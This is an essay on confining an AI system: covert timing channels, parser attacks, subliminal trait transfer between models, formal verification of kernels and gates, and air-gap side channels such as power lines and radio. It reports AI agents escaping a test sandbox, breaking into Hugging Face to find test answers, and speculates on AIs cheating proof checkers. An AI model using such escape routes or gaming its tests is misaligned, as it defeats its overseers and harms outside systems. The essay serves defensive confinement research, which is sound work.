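Even a link meant to carry data only into an enclosure usually has a path out, because the sender needs a receipt for each message. Without one, it may delete its only copy before the message has arrived. *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes* (Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) describes how the computer inside can encode information by sending each receipt after either 1 or 2 milliseconds.

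The capacity of this code is easy to work out. Let N(t) be the number of different series of receipts that last exactly t milliseconds. Each series ends with a wait of either 1 or 2 milliseconds, so

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

These are the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. The receipts alone can therefore carry log₂(1.618), or about 0.69, bits per millisecond. That is almost 700 bits per second, seven times the rate at which the Orange Book called a leak "high".

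Sending receipts at fixed intervals would stop this, but the interval would have to suit the slowest case. The US Naval Research Laboratory developed a faster alternative called the pump, a device that sits between the two computers. When the outside computer sends a message, the pump stores it and issues the receipt itself. It then passes the message inward and waits for the inside computer's receipt, which it does not forward. The pump keeps a running average of the inside computer's recent response times and delays each outward receipt by a random time whose mean is that average. Kang and colleagues report that the basic pump performs as well as an ordinary store-and-forward link with no such protection.

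The average has to follow the inside computer's speed. Otherwise, the outside computer could send messages faster than the inside one reads them and fill the pump's storage. The inside computer can therefore still signal by working slowly for a while and then quickly. *Directed information and the NRL network pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2010) later analysed the pump as a communication system with feedback.

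Building the pump also showed how easily extra paths can arise. Networks handle a message in layers, and more than one layer sends receipts. One of the two prototypes randomized the receipts that applications send each other, and the other randomized the receipts sent by TCP, a lower layer that checks delivery. In each case the designers had to make sure the inside computer couldn't affect the receipts at any other layer.

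The pump suits a navy database that has to keep up with its users. The operators of an oracle that answers a few questions a day can instead release its answers at fixed intervals, which gives the AI no influence over the timing.

### When a short message is enough

Capacity measures the rate at which a channel can carry information in the long run, and Moskowitz and Kang objected that a low capacity doesn't rule out harm when a short message is enough to cause it. They describe a noiseless channel that takes one clock tick to send its first bit, two for the second, four for the third, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 ticks, so the average rate, n/(2^n − 1), approaches zero as n grows, and the channel's capacity is exactly zero. Yet it delivers four bits in 15 ticks without error, and if a tick is one second, it delivers 20 bits in about 12 days. A channel that carries 100 bits in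 its first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity.

One proposal is to add a "small message criterion", which states how long a message the designers will tolerate, in how much time, and with what fidelity. For example, a designer might accept a 10-bit leak if it takes a week but not if it takes a second. The criterion can be stricter for more sensitive secrets.

An oracle's keepers need to be stricter about running time than the Orange Book's guideline, because leaked bits add up under the 2^n bound and a slow leak gets worse the longer the oracle runs. The busy-or-idle signal that a watcher misreads 49% of the time leaks only about one bit an hour, hundreds of times below the lowest rate in the guideline. Over a year it leaks about 9,000 bits, the size of three copies of the Slammer worm.

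### What the receiver does with the message

The same number of bits can be harmless to one receiver and dangerous to another. If a 5-bit message lights one of 32 lamps, a tester can try all 32 messages in a few minutes, but nobody can try all 2^24,000 possible pages of text. Reading a rich file, such as a PDF, is also much more complicated than lighting a lamp, because the program has to parse the file, working out from the raw bytes where each piece begins and ends and how the pieces fit together.

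Bratus, in *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, a guide from the US defense research agency DARPA, explains how parsing goes wrong. Suppose a message gives a field's length as ten characters, but the field contains a hundred. A program that doesn't check for the mismatch sets aside memory for ten characters, copies in all hundred, and overwrites the adjacent memory. Other parts of the program then use data that the sender chose, so a message that should only be read can change what the receiving computer does. The reverse mistake can leak data. In the Heartbleed vulnerability, programs relied on a value in the incoming message and sent back unrelated contents of their memory.

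A program usually has to parse a message to find its signature, so an attack on the parser can succeed before the program has checked who sent the message.

Many programs "sanitize" their input by searching for byte sequences known to cause trouble and changing them. Bratus advises against this in high-security systems. Attackers find ways around it, and the changes can turn a harmless message into a harmful one. Sanitizing also relies on a list of known attacks, so it can miss new ones.

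Bratus recommends writing an exact description of the format, down to the individual bits, and generating the parser from it automatically. The parser rejects any message that departs from the description. If the generator is correct, this stops attacks that rely on malformed input, including those nobody has thought of. The approach also favours simple formats, because people can describe them completely. But it doesn't stop a well-formed message with harmful content, such as a valid file containing a blueprint with a hidden flaw.

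A data diode protects the receiver by letting data flow in only one direction. If an AI's answers leave through a diode, the AI can't use that link to try an attack, watch how the receiver responds, and adjust. Governments use diodes in cross domain solutions, which the Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) describes as trusted systems that control the flow of data between networks with different security policies. An earlier guide from the Directorate (2019) lists diodes and content filters among the common parts of these systems, and the transfer of fixed-format messages among their uses. According to GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), part of New Zealand's government security manual, how far a filter lowers the risk depends on how much assurance an agency can place in it.

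A data diode doesn't limit how much information leaves, and it doesn't protect the receiver from the first message. The Slammer worm took over each machine with a single packet and needed no reply. A diode therefore works best with a short, fixed message format and a simple receiver. The sender also gets no confirmation that messages arrived, so it may have to send everything several times.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a package store. According to OpenAI (2026), the test environment allowed network access only for installing packages through this store. That channel seemed narrow, but the software receiving the models' requests was complicated. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. Jessica Ji, a security researcher at Georgetown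 University, told Gold that companies should isolate such tests more aggressively, even if engineers have to fly to a data center and plug in.

### When the receiver is another model

Developers often train new models on text that other models wrote. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered that this can pass on traits the text never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

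1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. They ask it to continue sequences such as 192, 437, 362 with up to ten more numbers of at most three digits.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They train a student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining numbers, without telling it anything about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

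The student often names the owl even though the filtering was substantial. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the filter removed 23–38% of the number data. But the original experiments found the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model. For example, the love of owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note in *Beyond Owls* (2026).

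The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat 87% of the time when training could adjust only a low-rank adapter, a very small add-on to the model, but 3% of the time when training could change all the weights.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded that the effect is a by-product of such adapters. Feng and colleagues dispute this because they also got transfer with full training when they used far more data. Nief and colleagues' other finding, that the trait may appear only in a familiar context, is harder to dismiss. One student named the wolf 97.9% of the time under the system prompt (the standing instructions) used in its training, but 0.9% of the time under a different one. The untrained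 model named it 8.9% of the time.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student that learns to imitate those numbers learns a similar shift, and with it the liking for cats. When Blank and colleagues removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Different models represent concepts differently, which would explain why it matters so much that the teacher and student share a base model.

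It may not be strictly necessary, though. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between small models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, but it was much weaker. Among students that beat every control, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data.

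Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. In one family of small models, this preserved 40–92% of the transfer. The trait was largely encoded in how often each number appeared, so an inspector reading the sequences one at a time would have found nothing.

In other experiments, students picked up more worrying traits than a love of owls. Dubiński and colleagues gave a teacher a hidden rule, to answer in French when a prompt contains a female name, and trained a student on its number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names. Another student, whose teacher cheated at chess, tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens.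 These probabilities carry much more information than the numbers alone, and a keeper who releases only the numbers withholds them.

Ordinary prose can also transmit a model's traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models picked up a teacher model's preference for dolphins from its faithful paraphrases of other text. The preference rose by about 19 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by about 18 when the text contradicted the preference.

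For confinement, subliminal learning is a good example of an unforeseen channel. The teacher's trait got through a strict format without any attempt to send it. A cap on bits would have done better, and setting one would not have required knowing about subliminal learning. Ten three-digit numbers carry at most about 100 bits, so 25,800 sequences carry up to 2.6 million bits, far more than an oracle giving one 10-bit answer a day would release in a lifetime.

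Keepers who want to release more than that can refuse to train other models on the AI's output, or at least avoid students that share its base model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that detects and prevents the transfer without harming the student's performance on its task. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking which model produced the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. That works when researchers can measure the teacher's behavior, but people confine an AI largely because they don't trust tests to reveal everything about it.

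## What does a formally verified computer rule out?

A narrow interface depends on a device that fixes the timing, pads the answer and rejects everything else. The 2^n bound holds only if the device has no bug that the AI can exploit. Formal verification covers every possible input to the device, whereas testing covers only the inputs that the keepers try.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain that no finite list of passed tests can establish that a program has no exploits, unless the program is so simple that a tester can try every case. One example is enough to show that a program has an exploit, but the claim that it has none covers all possible inputs. They also prove that a cleverer tester finds more exploits but still gives up on infinitely many exploitable programs. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment that its agents escaped from in July 2026.

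### What the proof establishes

Verification compares a program with a specification, which is a precise description of what the program may do. Let P(s, e) be the set of results the program can reach from a starting state s after a series of events e, and let S(s, e) be the set of results the specification permits. The proof shows that

P(s, e) ⊆ S(s, e) for every s and every e.

For a device on an AI's output path, e includes every series of signals the AI could send, so the proof doesn't depend on a list of attacks.

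A finite proof can cover infinitely many series of events because it works one step at a time. Suppose the specification allows one bit of output per minute. The program's state matches the specification's state when both have counted the same number of bits sent in the current minute. The two match at the start, when both counts are zero. The prover then shows that if they match before an event, they still match after it, whether a valid bit arrives, garbage arrives, or the clock ticks. They therefore match after any series of these events, however long.

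### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undo every other protection on the machine. A microkernel keeps this part small by having ordinary programs do jobs such as controlling devices.

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proves that the kernel's C code follows an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel does. The proof uses a second, more detailed specification that adds the data structures and algorithms. It shows that the detailed specification follows the abstract one, and that the C code follows the detailed one.

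The proof places no limit on how ordinary programs change the memory they have access to, so it covers hostile programs as well as buggy ones, however intelligent they are. If its assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop, or take it over with a malformed request. That rules out buffer overflows in the kernel, the type of bug that let the Slammer worm into database servers.

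The verification also exposed 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 already found through student projects and an effort to adapt seL4 to other processors. The finished kernel was still fast, taking 224 processor cycles to pass a message from one program to another, compared with 206 for a hand-tuned kernel of the same family.

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covers about 7,500 of them. The proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on general tools and methods. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years.

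### Keeping two programs apart

A kernel that follows its specification could still leak information if the specification allows it. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues addressed this in *seL4* (2013) by proving that information flows only along permitted paths. The keepers set these paths by dividing the machine into partitions and stating which may send information to which. For example, an AI in one partition could pass messages to a reporting program in another, while the reporting program could send nothing back.

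Murray and colleagues assumed that all programs in all partitions are malicious, work together, and know the kernel's code. This is Lampson's problem of a leaking program with an accomplice. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel. The seL4 proof roughly does this for storage channels inside the kernel, such as his file lock, because the proof fails wherever such a channel exists.

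Several attempts did fail, and each failure revealed a channel. Some were well known to experts, such as a type of message that makes the sender wait for the receiver. Others were less obvious. For example, deleting a capability (a token that gives a program access to something) could have an effect visible to another partition. Murray and colleagues closed these channels by forbidding these operations between partitions.

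The theorem does not cover timing. The kernel gives each partition a fixed slice of time, but a program can delay the next partition's start by making a request just before its own slice ends. Murray and colleagues described this leak and ways to close it. They also argued that ordinary modern hardware can't fully prevent timing channels, so designers can only reduce their capacity.

### The list of assumptions

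The developers' page seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the proofs to apply. The main items are below.

| Assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code are correct (on ARM processors) | An ordinary bug |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state | An ordinary bug |
| The processor and memory behave as the model predicts | A faulty chip, tampering, or a cosmic ray that changes memory |
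| No device misuses direct access to memory | A faulty or hostile driver for a network card |
| The hardware model includes every path for information (needed only for secrecy) | Timing, which the developers know the model leaves out |

The original proof also assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, worked correctly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues removed that assumption in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* by proving that the machine code matches the C.

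A short list of assumptions is much easier to examine than thousands of lines of code. But the hardware assumptions are brief and cover a great deal, and hardware has produced some serious surprises.

### When the hardware differs from the model

In 2014 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel described an effect now known as Rowhammer. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed close together. Reading one row repeatedly can disturb the next row until some of its bits flip. A program can therefore change memory that it has no permission to write to.

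In seL4's model, memory changes only when something writes to it. Rowhammer lets a program flip bits in memory without writing to them, and the program can partly control which bits flip. The proof then no longer describes the machine, though the attack doesn't expose a mistake in the proof itself. Chip makers have added countermeasures, and researchers have found ways around several of them.

Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, are attacks that use timing to read secrets the kernel was supposed to protect. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory. A program can detect those traces by timing its own reads, because data in the cache arrives sooner.

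Rowhammer is the more direct threat to confinement, because an AI that flipped the right bits could change what the kernel allows it to do. Spectre and Meltdown would mainly help an AI read secrets, such as its keepers' passwords. But an AI can also use the cache as a covert channel to another program on the same processor.

All three problems fall under assumptions that seL4's developers had listed, so a keeper can use the list to decide where to look for trouble. But one assumption, "the hardware works as the model predicts", is so broad that it covers almost any hardware surprise, and the list didn't help anyone predict Rowhammer.

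### Repairing the timing leaks

In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison describes an effort to close timing channels inside the processor using a method called time protection. Where the hardware allows it, the kernel divides a resource between programs, for example by giving each its own part of a large cache. Where it can't divide a resource, the kernel wipes it before the next program runs. The wiping time can depend on what the last program did, so the kernel then waits until the longest possible wiping time has passed. This is the same remedy as releasing an oracle's answer at a fixed time.

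The kernel needs hardware support to close some channels. Tests on Intel-type and ARM processors found that they had no instruction for wiping some of their internal memory, some of which also could not be turned off. The kernel could not close the resulting channels. Sison's group has since worked with ETH Zürich on an open processor design that has the missing instructions.

The proof that seL4 enforces time protection is still under way, and it will apply only to processors with those instructions. In *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, Liang (2025) worked on one step of the proof, which is to show that the C code touches only the memory it should.

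Programmers learn what seL4 does from an English manual. Sison also reports that nobody has yet proved that the formal specification provides everything the manual describes. A verified program running on seL4 may therefore rely on behavior that the kernel's proof doesn't guarantee.

### Proofs that reach the wires

Another approach is to verify a much smaller machine, including its circuits. Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich introduced a system for this, called Knox, in *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (2022). A hardware security module is a small device that holds a secret and does one job with it, such as signing documents. One of the three modules they verified generates the short codes people use to log in. It has 2,950 lines of circuit description and 360 lines of software. Apart from the standard formula for the codes, its specification is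 10 lines long.

The proof covers the signal on every wire at every tick of the device's clock. It shows that a forger who can get answers from the specification, but doesn't know the device's secret, could imitate these signals so well that no outsider could tell the difference. The real signals therefore reveal nothing beyond the permitted answers. For example, if a device takes slightly longer to sign when its secret key contains more ones, a forger who doesn't know the key can't reproduce the delays, so the proof fails and the developers learn about the leak.

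Knox could not handle the complicated software behind modern digital signatures. Its successor, Parfait, can handle it because it splits the proof into stages, from the specification through the C code to the circuit. In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues used Parfait to verify a signing device with 2,300 lines of code and 13,500 lines of circuit description against a 40-line specification. Moving their applications to a second processor took two extra hours.

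These proofs assume an attacker who can set every input wire and read every output wire at each tick. They don't cover radio emissions, heat or power use. They also apply only to simple processors, and Athalye and colleagues write that verifying fast Intel and AMD chips would need new techniques.

### Where the remaining bugs are

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three verified systems that run across several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or caused wrong results. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, pointed out that the bugs were in the specifications, the tools, and the code connecting the verified parts to the rest of the machine. In more than eight months, Fonseca's team found no bugs in the verified protocols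 themselves.

A test in April 2026 had a similar result. AI agents had written lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved parts of it correct. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent then ran the program on about 105 million inputs, many of them malformed. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found a buffer overflow in the runtime, the supporting software that every program in the same language relies on. It also found that a malformed file could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

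A file of 156 bytes, or about 1,250 bits, triggered the overflow. That is less than half the size of the Slammer worm. The test shows how little data may be needed to reach a flaw just outside what a proof covers, though it did not show that an attacker could take over a computer this way.

A specification can also be too weak, as the lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* point out. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem. Similarly, a specification that an AI's output device "never sends more than one bit per minute" is too weak if it doesn't specify when in the minute the bit leaves.

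### Cheaper proofs, and attacks on the checker

Until recently, people verified so little software mainly because it took so much labor. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* attributes the field's most impressive results to years of tedious work by very clever people. AI has greatly reduced the labor required. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), lean-zip, a compression program, took one expert two months and about 660 sessions with Claude Code. The seL4 kernel took 20 person-years. The comparison is loose because a compression program is simpler than a kernel, but the difference is very large.

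People can use an AI's proofs without trusting the AI, as long as they trust the program that checks the proofs. Lean, the language of lean-zip, is also a proof checker. Its core, called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), is kept small so that people can examine it closely. In 2026, people using AI found several ways to make the kernel accept invalid proofs.

On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a bug that let a malicious program get any statement accepted as a theorem (Lean, 2026). Patrick Hulin had discovered it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug did not defeat the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs, but another, which they fixed six days later, did. The second bug came to light through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the false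 proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that someone else had written in another programming language. The proof exploited unrelated bugs in the two checkers.

Lean fixed more such bugs in August. OpenAI's internal models had helped find one of them, and an OpenAI agent then built two working exploits for it. Nanoda rejected both exploits, but both Lean and nanoda accepted a false proof based on another of the August bugs.

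The rest of the software around the kernel can also fail. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to approve a nonsensical short proof by exploiting a function that cuts up text. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns about a shortcut that makes a proof depend on Lean's entire compiler, and reports that compiler bugs have already produced "proofs" of false statements.

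Someone writing an honest proof is unlikely to run into these bugs, so the bugs cast little doubt on seL4, whose proofs people wrote for a different checker. The bugs matter much more if a confined AI writes the proof that its own enclosure is secure. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a public wager, one bettor argues that training models to produce machine-checked proofs will teach some of them to cheat the checker, since this kind of training often produces models that cheat. A keeper can reduce the risk by having people or a more trusted model write the proof, and by running it through several checkers.

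### Can anyone specify "safe"?

Some researchers want to go much further than verifying kernels. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only path to advanced AI that guarantees people stay in control. However intelligent an AI is, it can't prove a false mathematical statement or break a limit that mathematics imposes. People would therefore write precise rules for which actions are allowed, and build machines that carry out an action only if it comes with a proof that it obeys the rules. They wouldn't need to understand the AI that proposed the action. AI would do most of the proving, which would make the approach affordable.

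An AI can't prove a falsehood, but the bugs in Lean show that it may be able to make a checker accept one. It seems possible to reduce this risk, because a checker can be small and many people can attack it before anyone relies on it.

A more serious objection is that proofs apply to models, and no model of the world is complete. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that "provably safe" AI is feasible and adds that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physics changes. Rowhammer suggests that the problem is more ordinary, since it required no new physics and depended on a detail of memory chips that the model had left out.

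People are even harder to model. A rule such as "this answer must not persuade the reader to do something harmful" can't be stated precisely, because nobody can write down how every reader will react to every page. Even if an AI wrote all the proofs, someone would still have to state what to prove.

Supporters can reply that a rule can prevent some harms without describing them directly. For example, a rule that a drone must stay below 100 meters is easy to state and requires no theory of people. They can also say that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that writing a proof at least requires stating them. Both replies are good, but they defend narrow guarantees about particular machines, not a guarantee that an AI's effects on the world will be safe. Narrow guarantees may still be enough for confinement, because a rule that one bit leaves each minute is much simpler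 than a rule that nobody comes to harm.

### How much of a data center needs a proof?

An AI data center is far beyond what anyone has verified. Linux, which runs most such machines, has about 40 million lines of code. At seL4's rate of 20 person-years for 7,500 lines, verifying all of it would take more than 100,000 person-years, or 32,000 at the lower rate estimated for a repeat project. Any one machine uses only part of Linux, but it also runs software for its graphics processors (GPUs), network cards and power controllers, much of which its owners can't inspect. Data centers also rely on many processors running at once and on devices with direct access to memory, and the 2013 information-flow proof excluded both.

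AI-written proofs could change these numbers quickly, and some companies are already working to verify larger systems. *A Formal Specification of the NOVA Microhypervisor* (Dang, Swasey and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan by engineers at BlueRock Security to verify everything needed to run customers' untrusted systems on shared machines. But making proofs easier to write doesn't supply missing specifications, especially for chips whose makers keep the details secret. Existing proofs also don't automatically carry over between processors and settings, so seL4 has different proofs for different ones.

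*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes verifying only the hypervisor, the program that controls the AI's access to the hardware. The AI's code runs on its own processor cores with its own memory, and the hypervisor runs on separate cores with memory that isn't wired to the AI's cores. The hypervisor can pause the AI, read its memory and advance it one instruction at a time. To use a network or a GPU, the AI writes a request to a small shared area of memory, and the hypervisor decides whether to carry it out.

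This separation protects against unforeseen channels more than the proof does. The AI can't use cache timing to spy on the hypervisor because they share no cache, and it can't use Rowhammer on the hypervisor's private memory because that memory is on separate chips. Separating the hardware this way in 2010 would have protected the hypervisor's private memory from Rowhammer and Spectre years before anyone described them. The shared area still needs care, because it is a deliberate path between the two sides.

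Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor formally verified, and they keep it simple to make that practical. But their design also relies on a detector for AI misbehavior, and they don't specify how it would work. The proof would not cover a bug or blind spot in that detector. In its normal mode, the design also puts no fixed limit on how much the AI may send out. They do not report building a Guillotine machine, so its speed is unknown too. Speed could be a problem because every request to a GPU has to go through the hypervisor.

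Keepers who need only short answers can verify much less. They can treat the whole data center as hostile and put a small verified gate on its only output wire. Suppose the gate accepts one bit per minute from the AI. Let x and y be any two complete records of the signals the AI might send to the gate, and let b(x) and b(y) be the bits the gate accepts from each. The theorem to prove is:

if b(x) = b(y), then the gate's output is the same at every clock tick.

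After n minutes, the outside world can then have received at most 2^n different signals, even if signals that differ only in timing are counted as different.

Knox and Parfait prove a different theorem, about secrets stored inside a device. But the devices they verify are more complicated than this gate, which needs no cryptography and could be smaller than the login-code device. Verifying the gate therefore looks achievable with existing methods. Confinement would still require that the manufactured chip match the circuit description and that the AI have no other way out, such as a power line or a radio signal.

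The gate works less well as the answers get longer. It can guarantee that a page of text has 3,000 characters and is sent at noon, but not how the page will affect its reader. Live connections are even harder to verify. A proof about the package store that OpenAI's agents escaped through would have needed a long specification. Copying a fixed set of packages into the environment before the test and then removing the connection would have made that proof unnecessary.

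## Can physical isolation close the channels that remain?

A verified gate controls a single wire. The computers behind it also draw power, give off heat, make noise and break down, and any of these can affect something outside without passing through the gate. Keepers use physical isolation to deal with these effects, usually starting with an air gap, which cuts every link to outside networks.

That step alone would have stopped the OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other companies in 2026. It removes the fastest way out, which also leads to the most computers.

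Physical isolation removes only network connections. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024), a survey of attacks on isolated computers, lists the channels that remain: sound, radio waves, magnetic fields, light, heat, vibration, power lines, and people who carry things in and out. Mordechai Guri works at Ben-Gurion University in Israel and has built many of these attacks.

### Signals from isolated computers

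A busy processor draws more current than an idle one. The extra current warms the machine, strengthens the magnetic field around its wires and shows up on the power line. A program can therefore signal by alternating between working and idling, as Lampson's did, and someone with the right sensor can read the signal without touching the computer. *PowerHammer* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) showed that the signal on the power line travels at least as far as the electrical panel for the whole floor. *ODINI* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) picked up the signal from the magnetic field instead, using a sensor near the computer.

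Data moving along a cable, or between a processor and its memory, also gives off weak radio waves. In *RAMBO*, Guri (2024) used a computer's memory to send messages this way. In *TEMPEST-LoRa*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a video cable, with the monitor off, to send signals that ordinary commercial receivers could decode.

A computer's speakers can emit sound too high for people to hear, and a smartwatch can receive it, as Guri showed in *SmartAttack* (2025). Removing the speakers helps, but researchers have also sent signals with fans, hard disks and power supplies. In *SPECTER* (2026), Choi, Jung and Yoon used a computer's control over the devices plugged into it to make a phone start and stop charging in a pattern that encoded a message.

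The table gives the best results from these experiments and two older ones. The greatest distance and the highest speed often come from different tests. The last column shows how long a page of text (24,000 bits) would take to send at the highest speed.

| Medium | Source | Distance | Bits per second | Time for a page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from a video cable | Sun and colleagues | up to 87.5 m | up to 21,600 | 1 second |
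| Radio from memory | Guri, *RAMBO* | 3 m | 1,000 | 24 seconds |
| Radio from memory | Guri, *RAMBO* | 7 m | 100 | 4 minutes |
| Power line | Guri and colleagues, *PowerHammer* | at the computer's own cable | 1,000 | 24 seconds |
| Power line | Guri and colleagues, *PowerHammer* | at the floor's electrical panel | 10 | 40 minutes |
| Light from a keyboard | Guri, *Mind The Gap* | line of sight | hundreds | a minute or two |
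| Ultrasound to a smartwatch | Guri, *SmartAttack* | over 6 m | up to 50 | 8 minutes |
| Magnetic field | Guri and colleagues, *ODINI* | up to 1.5 m | up to 40 | 10 minutes |
| USB power, seen as a light on a mouse | Choi and colleagues | line of sight | 1 | 7 hours |
| USB power, seen as a phone charging | Choi and colleagues | phone plugged in | 0.2–0.25 | 27 hours |
| Heat | BitWhisper, listed by Choi and colleagues | neighboring computer | 0.0003–0.002 | 4 months |

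Conditions are often worse than this. In *PowerHammer*, a desktop PC sent 1,000 bits per second without errors, but a server, which is closer to what an AI runs on, reached only 100. At 500, the receiver misread 26% of the server's bits. In *SmartAttack*, a laptop sending 50 bits per second had an error rate of 12.5% at six meters, and the whole message was lost at eight. Choi and colleagues got no signal at all from some combinations of computer and device.

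Even the best results are far too slow for stealing weights. The fastest radio channel that Sun and colleagues list, the earlier BitJabber, carries up to 300,000 bits per second over less than three meters. At that speed, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take about 20 months to send. But most of the channels in the table can carry a page of text, or a program the size of the Slammer worm, within minutes.

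Software barriers don't help much. *RAMBO* worked from inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that keepers often use as a sandbox), with an error rate below 1%. *PowerHammer* and *ODINI* needed no special privileges, only permission to compute. A proof like seL4's limits what programs can do to each other's memory, but not how much current they draw.

### A program inside and a receiver outside

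In all of these experiments, the researchers had installed custom software on the isolated computer to send the signal and had set up a receiver nearby to detect it.

Much of a human spy's work is getting the software inside, but a confined AI is already there. If it is allowed to run its own code, it can write the software itself, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably read about these methods.

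The receiver is harder to arrange. *SmartAttack* works only if the attacker has infected both the watch and the computer. For the radio version of *SPECTER*, the antenna had to touch the USB cable. *TEMPEST-LoRa* comes closest to working without a planted receiver. LoRa is a long-range radio system for sensors. Companies have already installed LoRa gateways in many places to relay messages to the internet, and some of these gateways are open to outsiders. Someone still has to run the server that collects the messages.

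How much these channels matter therefore depends on whether the AI has an accomplice outside. A foreign intelligence service could supply a receiver and would welcome a cooperative AI. Without an accomplice, an AI could signal for years by flickering a light without affecting anything.

### USB drives and Stuxnet

In the real incidents Guri describes, malware reached isolated networks by less exotic means. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, targeted industrial control systems, particularly those in nuclear facilities, and spread to isolated networks partly on infected USB drives. It carried its own instructions, so it could do damage without a link back to its makers. In 2008, after a worm called Agent.btz got into classified US military networks, the Defense Department banned removable flash drives from government computers.

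People carry USB drives out of isolated networks as well as into them, so an escaping AI could leave by the route Stuxnet used to enter. USBCulprit, malware discovered in 2020, searches an isolated computer for documents and hides encrypted copies on a USB drive, which someone then carries to another network. A 256-gigabyte drive holds more data than *ODINI*'s magnetic signal could send in 1,600 years.

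### Two circuits that used unplanned physics

People worked out all of the channels above by reasoning about how computers behave. Two experiments from around 2000 are more worrying for anyone hoping to list every channel, because in both an automatic search found physical effects that nobody had planned for.

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip that engineers can rewire by loading a file. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), it had no clock of its own and no external components, which makes the task hard for a human designer. Thompson scored each candidate by running it on the real chip, and after thousands of generations one worked.

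The finished circuit occupied a ten-by-ten block of cells. Thompson could fix many of these cells at a constant value without harming the circuit's performance. But fixing some of the others made it worse, even though they had no wired path to the output. They must have influenced the circuit in some other way, perhaps through the shared power supply or the electric fields of neighboring wires.

The second experiment is Bird and Layzell's search for an oscillator, which produced circuits that picked up radio signals from nearby PCs. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Bird and Layzell found it difficult to explain exactly how even the genuine oscillators worked.

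Both experiments support the claim that a search scored only on results will use effects that the designers left out of their model of the machine. They also show that people may be unable to explain the result even when they can examine the finished circuit.

The experiments are weaker evidence about escape. The hidden influence in Thompson's circuit crossed only a small part of one chip. His circuit and the accidental radio also both came from searches that scored every trial, whereas an AI signalling through a wall gets no such feedback.

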